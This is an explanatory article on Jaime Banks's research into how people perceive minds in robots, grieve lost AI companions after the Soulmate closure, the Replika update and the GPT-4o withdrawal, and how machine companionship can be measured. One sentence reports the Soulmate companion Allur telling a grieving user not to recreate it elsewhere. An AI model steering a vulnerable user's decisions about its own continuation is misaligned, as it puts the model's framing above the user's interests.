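# Jaime Banks's research on AI companion users and the loss of companion chatbots

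## AI companions, and Banks's earlier work on how people see minds in machines

Jaime Banks is a communication scientist at Syracuse University's School of Information Studies. She studies the relationships people form with characters and machines, and in recent years especially with AI companions. An AI companion is a conversational AI with which a person has a continuing personal relationship, as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. Some people use an app built for the purpose, such as Replika or Character.AI. Others start with a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini and gradually come to use it the same way. Linthicum (2026), in *AI Companions*, a report written with six co-authors for Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". On that view, the same attachments and risks can arise with any chatbot that is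 capable enough.

### What a companion is made of

The user interacts with a persona, a named character that often has a face and a temperament. Several components work together to produce it. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, describe companions as applications that run on a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate replies), let the user customise a persona, and use memory to sustain a connection over time. They add that "platform and model dynamics" shape how people relate to the companion. The platform is the company's app, servers and rules about what a companion may do.

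A typical companion app sends the language model each message the user writes, along with a description of the persona, stored notes about the user and the most recent part of the conversation. The model generates a reply but keeps no record of the exchange, so continuity from one day to the next comes from what the app has stored and sends again.

Any one part of a companion can change or disappear while the others survive. If the company replaces the language model, the companion keeps its name, face and shared history but talks differently. If the stored memories vanish, it talks the same way but without details from past conversations. A new rule against romantic talk can alter the persona overnight and leave the memories untouched. A company can also close the platform altogether, as happened to users of the app Soulmate in September 2023. Even then, a user may still have saved conversations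 and a description of the character, and may try to rebuild it elsewhere on another model. Companion loss, the experience of a companion being deleted, shut down or changed so much that it no longer seems the same, covers all of these different events.

### From avatars to robots

Banks came to this subject through video games. After earning a doctorate at Colorado State University, she taught at the University of Toronto, West Virginia University and Texas Tech University, and she joined Syracuse in 2022. Her early research was about players and their avatars, the figures they control on screen. Some players regard the avatar as a tool, while others treat it as a character with its own aims and backstory. In WVU Today's *Jamie Banks* (2018), she described how players use that ambiguity after doing something nasty in a game: "I didn't do that. My avatar did that." She wondered what would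 happen to this shifting of responsibility once people dealt with machines they could not fully control.

The US Air Force Office of Scientific Research gave her $730,000 over three years to find out. The MARIA Project (Moral Agency in Robot-human InterActions) was planned as 11 studies, combining surveys, experiments and observation of people meeting a full-size humanoid robot. The grant came from an Air Force programme concerned with "properly calibrated trust" within teams of humans and machines. When the Texas public radio station KTTZ (2019) interviewed her in December 2019, Banks had moved to Texas Tech and was analysing data from the project's seventh part.

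She placed the work in human-machine communication, a young field. Researchers in the neighbouring field of human-robot interaction pay more attention to mechanisms, while Banks asked how people and machines make meaning together, "and if they do". She still emphasises this two-way exchange. In *Ghosting the Machine*, Banks (2026) objects to the common habit of calling relations with conversational agents "parasocial". Scholars use that word for one-sided, imagined relations with media characters, such as a viewer's fondness for a soap opera character, who does not answer back.

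### Two dimensions of a perceived mind

Banks's robot studies and later work on companions both draw on the idea of mind perception, which means seeing another entity as having mental capacities, whether or not it has them. Banks mostly relies on a 2007 account by the psychologists Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, who found that people judge minds along two dimensions, agency and experience. Agency is the capacity to think and act, which includes planning, remembering, communicating and self-control. Experience is the capacity to feel, which includes feeling pain, pleasure, fear, joy and hunger.

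An entity can score high on one dimension and low on the other. People see a typical adult human as high on both. They see a dog as high in experience and low in agency, because they think it can suffer and feel delight but don't expect it to plan ahead. They see a robot as having moderate agency and very little experience.

The difference matters because the two dimensions go with different moral judgements. As Banks and Li summarise the research, people who see agency in an entity tend to hold it morally responsible, and people who see experience in it tend to think that others can harm it. For example, an onlooker who sees agency in a robot is more likely to blame it for knocking a child over, and one who sees experience in it is more likely to think the child harms it by kicking it in return.

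People may perceive minds along more than two dimensions. In 2019, the psychologist Bertram Malle proposed three, splitting agency into a basic part (moving, perceiving, remembering) and a higher part (reasoning about people and about right and wrong). Some of Banks's robot studies use his three dimensions.

### Credit and blame

Banks studied how people assign moral responsibility to robots and humans in two experiments published in 2020. In the first, 402 American adults watched videos in which either a humanoid robot or a young woman, both called Ray, gave scripted answers to a series of moral dilemmas. Some participants saw Ray uphold a moral norm every time, and others saw Ray violate one every time. In the second, 92 residents of a city in the south-western United States put the same dilemmas to Ray in person. Participants rated how good each answer was and how responsible Ray was for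 it.

People judged bad conduct as bad whether a human or a robot was responsible. As Banks later told a university writer, "bad behavior is bad behavior, no matter if it's a human or a robot" (Cox, 2025, *Syracuse Professor Jaime Banks on the rise of AI companionship*). She added that machines nevertheless get less credit than humans when they behave well and more blame when they do not.

The evidence for that second claim is thinner than for the first. On most dilemmas, people's ratings of the robot and the woman hardly differed. The clearest exception was a question of fairness in the live experiment, where people rated the robot's unfair answer much worse than the woman's (2.1 against 4.4 on a seven-point scale). But they also rated its fair answer better (6.3 against 4.9), which looks like more credit. The evidence for less credit is a subtler pattern in the live data. Participants who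 trusted the woman more tended to think both that she had acted well and that she was responsible for it. Those who trusted the robot more tended to think that it had acted well but was *not* very responsible, as though the credit belonged to someone else, perhaps its designers. Banks also could not randomly assign people to the robot or the woman in the laboratory, because the robot was too large to keep moving, so the first 58 participants met the robot and the next 34 met the woman. "Less credit, more blame" is best taken as her interpretation of these results, though it is plausible.

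Banks later asked whether people use a mental shortcut when they first encounter a robot, judging its mind, morality and trustworthiness together. *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI* (Banks, 2024) reports three studies of this question. In the first, the three judgements did appear together. In the second, priming people could bring the shortcut to mind, which made their impressions more favourable. When she repeated the second study with a robot physically in the room, the pattern became unstable.

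### How people think a robot can be wronged

Morality also concerns those affected by an action. An entity has moral standing if its treatment matters morally for its own sake. A rule against smashing a neighbour's car gives the car no standing, because the rule protects the neighbour. Philosophers often call an entity with standing a moral patient, and many hold that it must be able to feel pain or pleasure. Some, such as Joanna Bryson, argue that granting robots this status would be wrong because they would then compete with people for resources.

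In her May 2021 paper *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, Banks distinguishes between whether a robot can be a moral patient, whether people ought to treat it as one, and whether people perceive it as one. She studied only the last question. Her 442 respondents, roughly representative of the US population, each watched a video of one of three robots introducing itself. One was humanoid, one resembled a spider, and one was a stationary machine with a single eye. All three were called Ray and gave the same speech. Respondents then wrote short stories in which a human treated Ray in a particular way. The prompts fell into twelve categories, with a good and a bad version for each of six areas of morality (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and liberty).

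Many of the stories could have been about people. In some, humans ask Ray how it is doing or avoid touching it without permission. In others, they hit it or call it a can opener. In one, a deli hostess asks a party of four whether they mean three, leaving Ray out of the count. Other respondents described wrongs specific to machines, such as treating Ray in a way that voids its warranty or unplugging it from a public socket to charge a phone. Some respondents' examples of loyalty included siding with the robots in an uprising.

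In Banks's reading, a robot's perceived standing depends on how people handle the boundary between human and machine. In the stories of good treatment, people tend to treat the robot as more like a human, by befriending it or defending its rights, while in the stories of bad treatment they treat it as an object. Even the kindness is often self-interested, as when characters defer to Ray because its knowledge is useful to them.

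The study cannot show how many people believe a robot can be wronged, because its prompts assumed that Ray could be treated well or badly, and Banks excluded responses that rejected this premise entirely. It shows how Americans in late 2020 could imagine wronging a robot when asked to. The robot's shape seems to have made little difference. *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies* (Banks, 2025) reanalyzed 1,395 of these stories and found largely the same themes for all three robots. The two exceptions both concerned liberty. People were most likely to write about leaving the spider-shaped robot to itself, which Banks suspects had more to do with keeping away from a spider than with respecting the robot's freedom.

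### Saying that a machine has a mind

*It feels, therefore it is* (Koban and Banks, 2023) separates mind perception from mind ascription, which is the explicit decision that an entity has a mind. A person can write a touching story about a robot, or talk to one politely, and still answer no when asked whether it has a mind. Older research had suggested that people always refuse to ascribe a mind to a computer, even just after treating it socially. Koban and Banks thought some of those refusals might reflect embarrassment at having been sociable with a very crude machine. In the *Jaime Banks* episode of the podcast The Road to Accountable AI, Banks compared companion users' attitude to a film viewer's willing suspension of disbelief.

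Kevin Koban of the University of Vienna is the paper's lead author and carried out the analysis. Banks, the second author, obtained the Air Force funding and supervised the project. They pooled six earlier studies by Banks and her collaborators, with a total of 967 participants. Everyone had watched or met the same humanoid robot, again called Ray, rated its capacities on Malle's three scales, and answered yes or no when asked whether it had a mind. In the two samples chosen to represent the US population, 38 per cent and 56 per cent said yes.

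Of the three scales, perceived feeling was the most strongly linked to answering yes. Each additional point on its seven-point scale multiplied the odds of a yes by 1.76, with the other two scales held constant. For someone with a 50 per cent chance of saying yes, one more point would raise that chance to about 64 per cent. The odds multiplier for perceived sensing and acting was 1.40, but this link was significant on its own only in the largest study. Seeing Ray as capable of social and moral reasoning made no detectable difference (1.08).

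On average, participants agreed that Ray could sense and act but doubted that it could feel. Koban and Banks suggest that feeling matters so much to whether people see a mind in a robot because people already expect robots to move and sense their surroundings. On this account, a robot that seems to have emotions violates those expectations and prompts people to reconsider what kind of thing it is. The data fit the reverse order equally well. Participants might have quickly decided that Ray had a mind and then rated its feelings to match. All the answers came after the encounter, and none of the six studies was designed for this question, so Koban and Banks present the result as exploratory.

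They also urge caution about extending it to machines without bodies, and name Replika and ChatGPT. Ray had a face and a body but no language model, and a hidden operator chose its lines from a prepared set. A companion app can talk fluently about feelings and any other subject for months, but the user may never see it outside a screen. Banks has since taken up the question with companions directly, with a $600,000 grant from the US National Science Foundation, announced in February 2025 in Syracuse University's *iSchool Professor Jaime Banks Secures $600,000 NSF Grant to Research Human Experiences* (2025).

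## The Soulmate shutdown study and later research on losing a companion

Banks's robot studies were mostly about first meetings, but the closure of Soulmate in September 2023 let her study the end of a relationship.

### A week's notice

Soulmate was an app offering text chat and voice calls, with only a few thousand active users. Many had come from the much larger Replika earlier that year, after it stopped its companions from engaging in erotic role-play. After the company that owned Soulmate changed hands, users learned that the app would shut down in about a week. Al-Sibai, in *Lonely Redditors Heartbroken When AI "Soulmate" App Suddenly Shuts Down*, retold some users' stories from interviews by the news site Insider.

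One woman, who went by Hilary Coyote, cried all night at the news. She asked her companion, Allur, whether she should recreate him on another app, and the chatbot told her not to. The day before the closure, she held a mourning ritual she had made up. Another user, Mike Hepp, asked his companion Sam a set of questions before the shutdown and used the answers to build a new version of her in an app called Kindroid. Kindroid has users write a backstory, so Hepp wrote one in which a hurricane destroyed the Soulmate developers' offices and he went looking for Sam. He said of the new version, "She really has picked up where we left off."

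Banks noticed users discussing the closure online. According to Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* (2025), she got ethics approval from her university within about 24 hours and posted a request on the users' forum. This speed let her question people while their companions were still running, whereas most studies of loss have to rely on memory.

### What the users told Banks

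In the days before and after the shutdown, 58 users answered Banks's open-ended questions about the loss, what they had decided to do about it, and how they were coping. Banks published the results in 2024 as *Deletion, departure, death*, in the Journal of Social and Personal Relationships. She analyzed the answers inductively, drawing her categories from what users wrote instead of choosing them in advance. This method suits a subject with little earlier research. It can identify the kinds of experience people have, but it does not reliably show how common each kind is.

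As the paper's title indicates, users understood what was happening as the deletion of software, a partner's departure, or a death. According to the abstract, most found the loss a complex experience, both emotional and technological, and described it as a metaphorical or literal death. A few people were merely disappointed, while one told Banks, "I feel like I'm losing the love of my life." Some lost more than one character. Cox quotes a participant who wrote, "She is dead along with the family we created," and that family included a dog.

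Users often worked through the coming loss with the companion itself, which has no close parallel in other kinds of bereavement. A companion in its last week can discuss its own ending and answer questions about its character, and users can draw on those answers to create its replacement. Most of Banks's participants coped as Hepp did, by recording the persona so they could recreate it on another platform.

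Whether that seemed possible depended on what the user thought the companion was. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) lists five views that Banks found in the study: the companion as a person, an idea, data, a platform or a mere function. Someone who thinks of the companion as data can export the data, and someone who thinks of it as an idea can describe it to another language model. If the companion is a function, another product may do the same job. But if it is inseparable from one app, it dies with the app, and any version elsewhere is only a copy. Users who saw the persona as portable tried to "reincarnate" it, while those who saw it as bound to Soulmate grieved an irrevocable death.

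### Why people grieved for something they knew was not a person

Banks's participants knew what they had been talking to. She summed up their attitude as "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are." This fits the distinction in her robot research between reacting to a machine socially and saying outright that it has a mind. Many participants said they had subscribed after a loss or a period of isolation, or that they were introverts or autistic, and that the companion had been a more satisfying friend than the people they knew. When it went, they lost a daily source of comfort, regardless of what they believed it was.

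Banks says that people generally know how to support a friend whose husband has died, but are much less likely to offer sympathy for the loss of a chatbot, and some will laugh. If others do not recognise the loss as legitimate, she told Syracuse University, "people may be going through deep grief with no support." Grief researchers call this disenfranchised grief, a term the sociologist Kenneth Doka introduced for grief over losses that society does not acknowledge. Soulmate's users partly avoided this problem by supporting one another in forums.

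Recruiting from the forum is also the study's main weakness, because Banks heard from people who cared enough to discuss the closure there and then write to a researcher about it. Rose Guingrich, a psychology researcher at Princeton, told Scientific American that people who answer surveys about companions are self-selecting. Banks's study probably missed both users who deleted the app without much distress and those who grieved entirely alone, the group she worries about most.

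The study is also limited to one small app. Many of its users had already left one platform for another, so they may have been unusually ready to rebuild a companion. The study has no comparison group, such as people who had lost a favourite game or a human friend. Banks collected the answers within days of the closure, so they cannot show whether the grief lasted or whether the rebuilt companions satisfied users for long.

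### Replika in 2023: the companion stays but changes

Many people had moved to Soulmate after a different kind of loss on Replika. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play everywhere. Companions that had flirted back now answered, "let's change the subject." Users kept their companion's name and face and could still talk to it, but many felt that somebody else was answering. Moderators of the Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March, the company let users who had joined before February restore the old version.

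De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, supplied some of the comparisons that Banks's study lacks. They asked 120 Replika users to imagine that various things they valued had ceased to exist, and to rate how much they would mourn each one on a 100-point scale. Replika averaged 64, behind a pet (75) but well ahead of a favourite brand (47). Users expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app as by losing Replika, but they expected to mourn Replika more. This supports Banks's work by suggesting that users who talk about grief mean something other than annoyance at losing a good product. However, the ratings are predictions by keen users, whom the researchers found through Replika's official forums with help from the company's chief executive.

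To see what users did after an actual change, the team analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from January and February 2023, using software to classify their emotional tone. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 a day after it. Some of that increase came from people posting more, since positive posts also rose, from 24 a day to 60. But the share of posts that were negative rose by about 11 percentage points, whereas it barely moved across the same dates in 2022. A later Replika update that added a feature produced no such rise.

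De Freitas and colleagues explain the reaction as "identity discontinuity". People tend to judge whether someone is still the same person more by deep traits, such as moral character and personality, than by appearance. On this view, a companion that suddenly turns cold is no longer the same companion, even if it keeps its name and face. Banks had studied users whose app had closed, and the Replika case extends her finding to users whose app kept running but whose companion changed.

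### GPT-4o and the users who would not move

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to the older GPT-4o. People protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company restored GPT-4o as an option. Lai, who works in the same Syracuse school as Banks, collected 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag on X over nine days. About 27 per cent of the posts expressed attachment to the model as a friend or companion, and about 13 per cent described depending on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so these figures describe a small group of committed campaigners and are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general.

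Much of the language matches what Banks heard. People wrote of grief, souls, and never having had the chance to say goodbye. But Lai found relatively few accounts of moving a companion elsewhere, which had been the main way of coping among Soulmate's users. Using Banks's categories, Lai attributes the difference to these users seeing the companion as inseparable from the platform, or more exactly from one model on it. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one of them wrote. For a user who believes this, copying Rui's description into another chatbot would not restore him, so the only remedy is to make the company bring the model back.

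Among the 31 posts that used the strongest language of compulsion, such as "forced" or "imposed", 52 per cent made claims about user rights or consent, compared with 15 per cent of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Talk of grief and friendship showed no similar increase. Thirty-one posts is a very small sample, and Lai treats the pattern as suggestive.

A simpler explanation for the lack of migration stories is that a hashtag calling for a model's return attracts people who want it back, and those who had moved on had little reason to post there. GPT-4o was also gone for only a few days, while Soulmate's users had no prospect of getting their app back. Other ChatGPT users did move their companions. "We started on GPT, and now he's running in Kindroid," one wrote on Reddit. Lai's argument is plausible for people like Rui's user, but it probably doesn't apply to everyone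 who becomes attached to a general chatbot.

The company behind a companion chatbot generally seems to have a large effect on these relationships. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026) found that people with ChatGPT companions experienced withdrawn models and new guardrails as more disruptive than their friends' views or public opinion.

### When rebuilding becomes a trap

The Kindroid quotation comes from Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, a study of endings across five Reddit communities. The three MIT Media Lab researchers started with 307,717 posts and used a language model to find those that seemed to be about the loss or disruption of a companion. They then read and coded about 800 by hand, stopping when further posts added nothing new.

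Their main finding was that users' reactions followed their interpretation of an event more closely than the technical facts, which strengthens Banks's account of coping. After the same update, one user might see a companion trapped behind a safety filter, another a dead companion, and a third a glitch. Users who called the companion by a personal name and "he" or "she" tended to write about heartbreak, while those who called it "it" tended to complain about the service.

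The study also raises a doubt about the coping strategy that most of Banks's participants chose. People who thought their companion could still come back often got stuck trying to retrieve it. One user repeatedly fed saved conversations and letters into new chats, expecting each time that the companion would "glitch, and die again", and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain." Saving a persona from Soulmate is much the same activity, but Banks saw it in its first days, when it looked like a solution.

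Individual users have had different experiences with rebuilding a companion. Hepp was happy with the new Sam. Sixth Tone reported on a Chinese user, Chen, who had modelled a companion on her former boyfriend in the chatbot app Doubao. When Doubao shut the feature down, she moved her data to one platform and paid for a new version on another, but it never felt the same. Nobody has yet followed people who rebuilt a companion and compared them, months later, with people who let theirs go, so it is hard to say whether rebuilding usually relieves grief or prolongs it.

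Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users who had ended the relationship themselves felt a greater sense of closure. This may be partly because people leave when they are ready to. But leaving by choice can still be painful. One married man, who deleted his companion because he was constantly thinking about her, wrote that he felt broken even though he knew "she was just lines of code."

### Measuring the effect across many platforms

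Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) conducted the largest study so far, *Disrupted Companionship*. They listed 30 times a company disrupted its users' companions between February 2023 and May 2026, including Soulmate's closure. For the 19 events with clear dates and enough discussion, they analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for changes in mood unrelated to companions.

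After a typical disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10 per cent, and the odds that it expressed stress rose by about 6 per cent. The odds of suicidal expression rose by about 12 per cent, although the range of plausible values just included no change. The rise in stress faded over the following days.

Do and colleagues separated events that removed something the relationship depended on, such as the companion itself or the ability to role-play romance, from events that did not. Events of the first kind multiplied the odds of suicidal expression by a further 1.46 and of loneliness by a further 1.35. This agrees with the Replika research that changes to an app can end a relationship even if the app keeps running.

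These numbers describe what communities wrote, and nobody assessed the individual writers. The software that detected suicidal expression relies on word patterns, so it may sometimes misclassify talk about a companion's death as talk about the writer's own. Most events were also chosen partly because users had visibly reacted badly, which would exaggerate the typical effect. Still, the study adds a baseline and outside communities for comparison, which Banks could not have assembled in a week, and its results point in the same direction as hers.

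### What companies might owe their users

Banks concluded in 2024 that designers need an ethic that plans for loss, and called for "designing for exit". Companies often have good reasons for ending or changing a companion. Half of the 30 disruptions that Do and colleagues listed arose from safety concerns or from rules set by regulators and other outside bodies. Character.AI, for example, barred users under 18 from open-ended chat in late 2025, after the suicide of a 14-year-old who had used the app intensively. Some of the young people affected described losing access as "absolute hell". The practical question is therefore often how to end a companion. The proposals since Banks's paper deal with warning users, giving them closure and letting them move a persona elsewhere.

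Advance warning is the least controversial measure. Soulmate users had a week to say goodbye and save what they could. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling users in advance that an immersive AI interaction would end reduced their feelings of loss, particularly among the more attached. In their own data, poor communication made no detectable difference to users' immediate reactions, but it was associated with a worse course of depression over the following days. Notice may help mainly when users can do something useful with it. Soulmate's owners gave adequate notice, by Do and colleagues' standard, but no practical help.

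Closure and portability are harder to reconcile. Poonsiriwong and colleagues want endings to be definite, because uncertainty keeps people trying to repair what they have lost. Their sample designs show a companion as a cloud, to signal from the start that it will not last. It eventually proposes a farewell and encourages the user to apply what they have practised to friendships with people. The designs have not yet been tested on grieving people. Lai, by contrast, wants companies to offer archives, continued access to old models, or ways to carry a relationship from one model to the next. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, go further and suggest insurance to keep the servers running, or contracts requiring a failing company to release its code.

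Knox and colleagues also count the lack of any natural end to these relationships as a harm in itself, since some users feel guilty about leaving a companion that seems to need them. A right to keep a persona forever could make that guilt worse. But a farewell designed by the company takes the decision to end the relationship away from users, and the GPT-4o protest suggests that some of them would object.

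Do and colleagues found that loneliness rose much more after disruptions without any practical support, with the odds multiplied by a further 1.49. They counted conversation export, access to an old model, refunds, farewell conversations and mental health resources all as support. The study did not compare support that helps users hold on to a companion with support that helps them let go, so the available data cannot show which works better.

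## Defining and measuring companionship with a machine

Banks's Soulmate study recorded how people described losing a companion, but it could not measure how much companionship they had felt before the loss. Anyone studying whether companions relieve or deepen loneliness has the same problem, because they must first distinguish companionship from ordinary chatbot use. In *Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Measurement of Machine Companionship*, Banks and Li (2025) looked for a definition in existing research and found that few scholars had written one.

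### What earlier studies measured

Banks and her Syracuse colleague Zhixin Li searched six databases for work dated from 2017, when Replika was released, to 2025. They screened about 5,000 titles and kept 71 works. The largest groups dealt with robots and voice assistants. Only 31 works defined companionship or a related idea such as friendship or love, and just four defined companionship itself. Many works instead described the machine, often by its benefits, such as comforting people or keeping them company.

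Together, the questionnaire studies measured more than 50 different concepts, most often intimacy, attachment and trust. Researchers usually borrowed the questions from work on human relationships, often without checking that they made sense for machines. One study adapted a measure of attachment to brands. The measures have so little in common that the studies' results are hard to combine.

Defining companionship by its benefits also makes some questions impossible to answer. If a researcher defines a companion as a machine that relieves loneliness, no survey could find that companions fail to relieve it, because a machine that failed would not count as a companion. Banks and Li therefore leave relief from loneliness, and the satisfaction of any other need, out of the definition and treat them as possible results of companionship.

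### The definition

They define machine companionship as an "autotelic, coordinated connection" between a person and a machine, one that "unfolds over time and is subjectively positive".

"Autotelic" means valued for its own sake. Someone who chats with a companion every evening because they enjoy its company meets this condition, but someone who would switch to any chatbot that wrote better cover letters does not. Banks and Li also count connections based on other activities people do for their own sake, such as playing games or acting out stories.

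The connection is coordinated if the person and the machine do something together, such as talking, sharing an activity or keeping each other company. It must also last beyond one pleasant conversation, though it may deepen or change over time. It is "subjectively positive" if the person feels good about the companion, themselves, what the two of them do, or the future they expect to have together.

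All of this describes the human side, so the machine does not have to feel anything or choose to take part. Banks and Li deliberately leave aside whether such a relationship is authentic, which they regard as mostly a moral or metaphysical question.

The most debatable part of the definition is "autotelic". Conversation was the most common shared activity in the works Banks and Li reviewed, but many works also described one side, usually the person, making a request and the other fulfilling it. Banks and Li considered widening the definition to include the practical motives they found, but decided that this would confuse using something with valuing it and make it harder to take machines seriously as social partners. They also admit to an "intuitive attachment to purist notions of friendship", so the requirement partly reflects an ideal.

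### From definition to questionnaire

Banks (2025) turned the definition into a questionnaire in *Measuring Machine Companionship*. She took most of the topics from the review. An exploratory study of public forum discussions, which she had done with three co-authors, provided the words ordinary users choose and some topics that scholars had overlooked, such as playfulness and the search for meaning.

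Banks and another scholar separately wrote candidate statements and cut them to 54. After comments from four expert reviewers, she reduced the list to 44. She dropped reverse-worded statements, reasoning that feeling alone, for example, is not the opposite of being together. Every statement began "My connection with [companion's name]", and respondents rated their agreement from 1 to 7.

All 467 respondents said they used text-based AI for social purposes. Banks found most of them through Prolific, a website that recruits people for surveys. The first 400 recruits mostly named general chatbots, so she sought out another 100 who used Replika or Character.AI and 20 more from Reddit. Respondents also had to paste in two conversations to show the companion existed. Even with the extra recruits, about 75 per cent of the companions were general chatbots, 20 per cent came from companion apps, and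 the rest were AIs built into social media.

Banks then used factor analysis, which finds groups of statements that a person tends to answer similarly. Each group may reflect a single underlying factor. A statement's loading measures how strongly it is related to a factor. Banks kept a statement only if its loading was at least .60 on one factor and no more than .40 on any other, and repeated the analysis until every remaining statement met both conditions.

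Twelve items remained in the scale. Seven measure eudaimonic exchange, a meaningful connection that improves the user, and include "makes me better" and "is fulfilling". The other five measure connective coordination, which means being together and caring for each other, and include "involves mutual care" and "is a strong bond".

Banks wrote statements for each part of the original definition, but none about time and only one about autotelic value passed the loading rules. That statement, "is meaningful in my life", could equally describe a useful career coach. A high score therefore shows that a person finds the connection rewarding or close, but not that they value it for its own sake.

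### How well the two factors hold up

Banks tested the 12 statements on 249 new users. The CFI, a common measure of fit where 1 is perfect, was .942, which Banks considers good. The RMSEA, which estimates how far a model misses the data, was .098. She calls this adequate but not ideal, and many researchers would want .08 or less.

The two factors also overlap heavily, with a correlation of .70 in the first sample and .77 in the second, so scores on one account for roughly half or more of the variation in the other. Banks tested a single-factor model, which fit the second sample much worse than the two-factor model did. Keeping two scores is therefore reasonable, although they measure closely related things.

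Two invented users show what the second score adds. Maya talks every night to Theo, a Replika companion she calls her partner. She rates the seven statements on eudaimonic exchange 6, 5, 6, 5, 6, 6 and 5, an average of 5.57, and the five on connective coordination 6, 6, 5, 6 and 7, an average of 6.00. Daniel plans his job search with ChatGPT, which he has named Max and thinks of as a colleague. He rates the statements on eudaimonic exchange 6, 6, 5, 5, 4, 5 and 6, and those on connective coordination 2, 3, 2, 2 and 2. The table compares both users' scores with the averages Banks reports for companions in intimate roles (friends, partners, spouses and siblings) and for associates, such as assistants and collaborators.

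| | Eudaimonic exchange | Connective coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Maya (invented) | 5.57 | 6.00 |
| Daniel (invented) | 5.29 | 2.20 |
| Average for intimate companions | 5.62 | 4.90 |
| Average for associates | 4.96 | 3.18 |

Maya and Daniel find their connections almost equally rewarding and differ clearly only in connective coordination. The groups Banks studied also differed much more in connective coordination (1.72 points) than in eudaimonic exchange (0.66). Individual scores varied widely around the averages, however, and just 40 respondents had an associate. Banks set no score at which a connection becomes companionship, so researchers can use the scale to compare people but not to determine whether Daniel has a companion.

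### Useful companions and companions valued for themselves

People who scored high on eudaimonic exchange, which meant calling the connection fulfilling and inspiring, tended to say that they used the AI because it was effective or efficient. The link was strong, and Banks had expected the opposite because she had built the questionnaire around connections valued for their own sake. People who scored high on connective coordination tended to have slightly weaker practical motives, as she had predicted.

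To make sense of this, she looked for combinations of the two scores that went with particular combinations of other answers, and found two patterns. In the one she calls "socioinstrumental", both scores are high, and people have practical motives but also feel that the AI gives them companionship. An example would be someone whose chatbot coaches them through a career change and who has come to think of it as a friend.

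In the pattern Banks calls "autotelic", connective coordination is high relative to eudaimonic exchange, and practical motives are weaker. People who fit this pattern see the companion as able to feel and as meeting their need for closeness. When they are shown pairs of circles that represent themselves and the AI, they tend to choose a pair that overlaps more. Maya's scores lean toward this pattern.

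These are patterns of correlation. Banks did not sort her respondents into two types, and one relationship could have elements of both patterns. She looked for these patterns only after seeing unexpected results. The broad patterns reappeared in the second sample, but some of the details did not. The socioinstrumental pattern still included practical motives and a feeling of companionship, but its links with positive mood and with seeing a mind in the AI became too weak to interpret.

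The large share of general chatbot users may have made useful companions look more typical than they are. People who pay for Replika might show the autotelic pattern more often, and the first sample included only about 90 users of companion apps. But connective coordination did not differ reliably between platforms in either sample. This gives some support to the view in the Stanford report by Linthicum and others that companionship is a way of using a chatbot and can develop on any capable one.

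Banks concluded that the definition should at least allow for connections that are "autotelic and/or self-interested". When Banks and Li used the scale in a 2026 experiment, they kept the original wording and presented the two patterns as different templates for companionship. Someone like the career changer may score high on both factors while valuing the chatbot largely for its help, which the scale would count as companionship but the original wording would not. The broader definition seems better, because people often value human friends for their help as well as their company.

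### Loneliness

Many critics worry that AI companions make people lonelier by replacing human contact. Banks asked both samples three standard questions about loneliness. In the first sample, people with higher eudaimonic exchange scores were slightly less lonely. Among people with the same connective coordination score, loneliness was 0.17 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation increase in eudaimonic exchange. Connective coordination was not linked to loneliness, and the two scores together explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in loneliness. In the second sample, neither score was linked to loneliness.

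Banks reads this as a sign that companionship and loneliness do not directly correspond. That fairly describes her respondents, but her study cannot show how companions affect loneliness. She surveyed each person only once, so she could not see whether their loneliness had changed, and all of them already had a companion, so she had no group without one for comparison. If lonely people are more likely to seek out a companion, and the companion then makes them less lonely, the two effects could cancel out and leave no correlation. The same could happen if companions helped some users and isolated others.

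### Whether the relationship is real, and who profits from it

Banks believes that public debate about these effects starts by mistaking relationships with chatbots for "parasocial" ones, the word Donald Horton and Richard Wohl introduced in 1956 for one-sided relationships. In *Ghosting the Machine*, she argues that relationships with chatbots involve reciprocity, which she defines as an exchange in which each side's actions depend on the other's. A chatbot's reply depends on what the user has just written, and the user's next message depends on that reply.

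Banks expects several objections to calling the relationship between a user and a chatbot social. One is that the relationship is too unequal, since the chatbot cannot refuse to answer. She replies that relationships between parents and children are also unequal but still social. Another is that users project feelings onto a machine that has none. She replies that people also project a great deal onto their dogs, and nobody calls those relationships parasocial.

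The comparison with dogs is of limited help because most people think dogs have feelings, even if owners misread them. Banks's definition of reciprocity is also very broad, and would cover a caller using an automated phone menu. She accepts that it is minimal and considers this a strength, since it does not depend on what machines are like inside. Banks does show that "parasocial" is the wrong word for a two-way exchange. But many people who call these relationships unreal mean that the companion does not care about the user, and she cannot answer them with a definition that leaves out inner states.

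Banks's concern is partly about policy. She cites a Wisconsin lawmaker who argued for legislation by warning of "unhealthy or even dangerous parasocial relationships" between young people and chatbots, but did not consider the risks of some bans and guardrails, such as the grief that followed restrictions on Replika. Banks also argues that fears about loneliness, suicide and "AI psychosis" go beyond what the causal evidence supports, and that the resulting stigma hurts users. She accepts that it is legitimate to ask whether companions displace human relationships or make people lonely.

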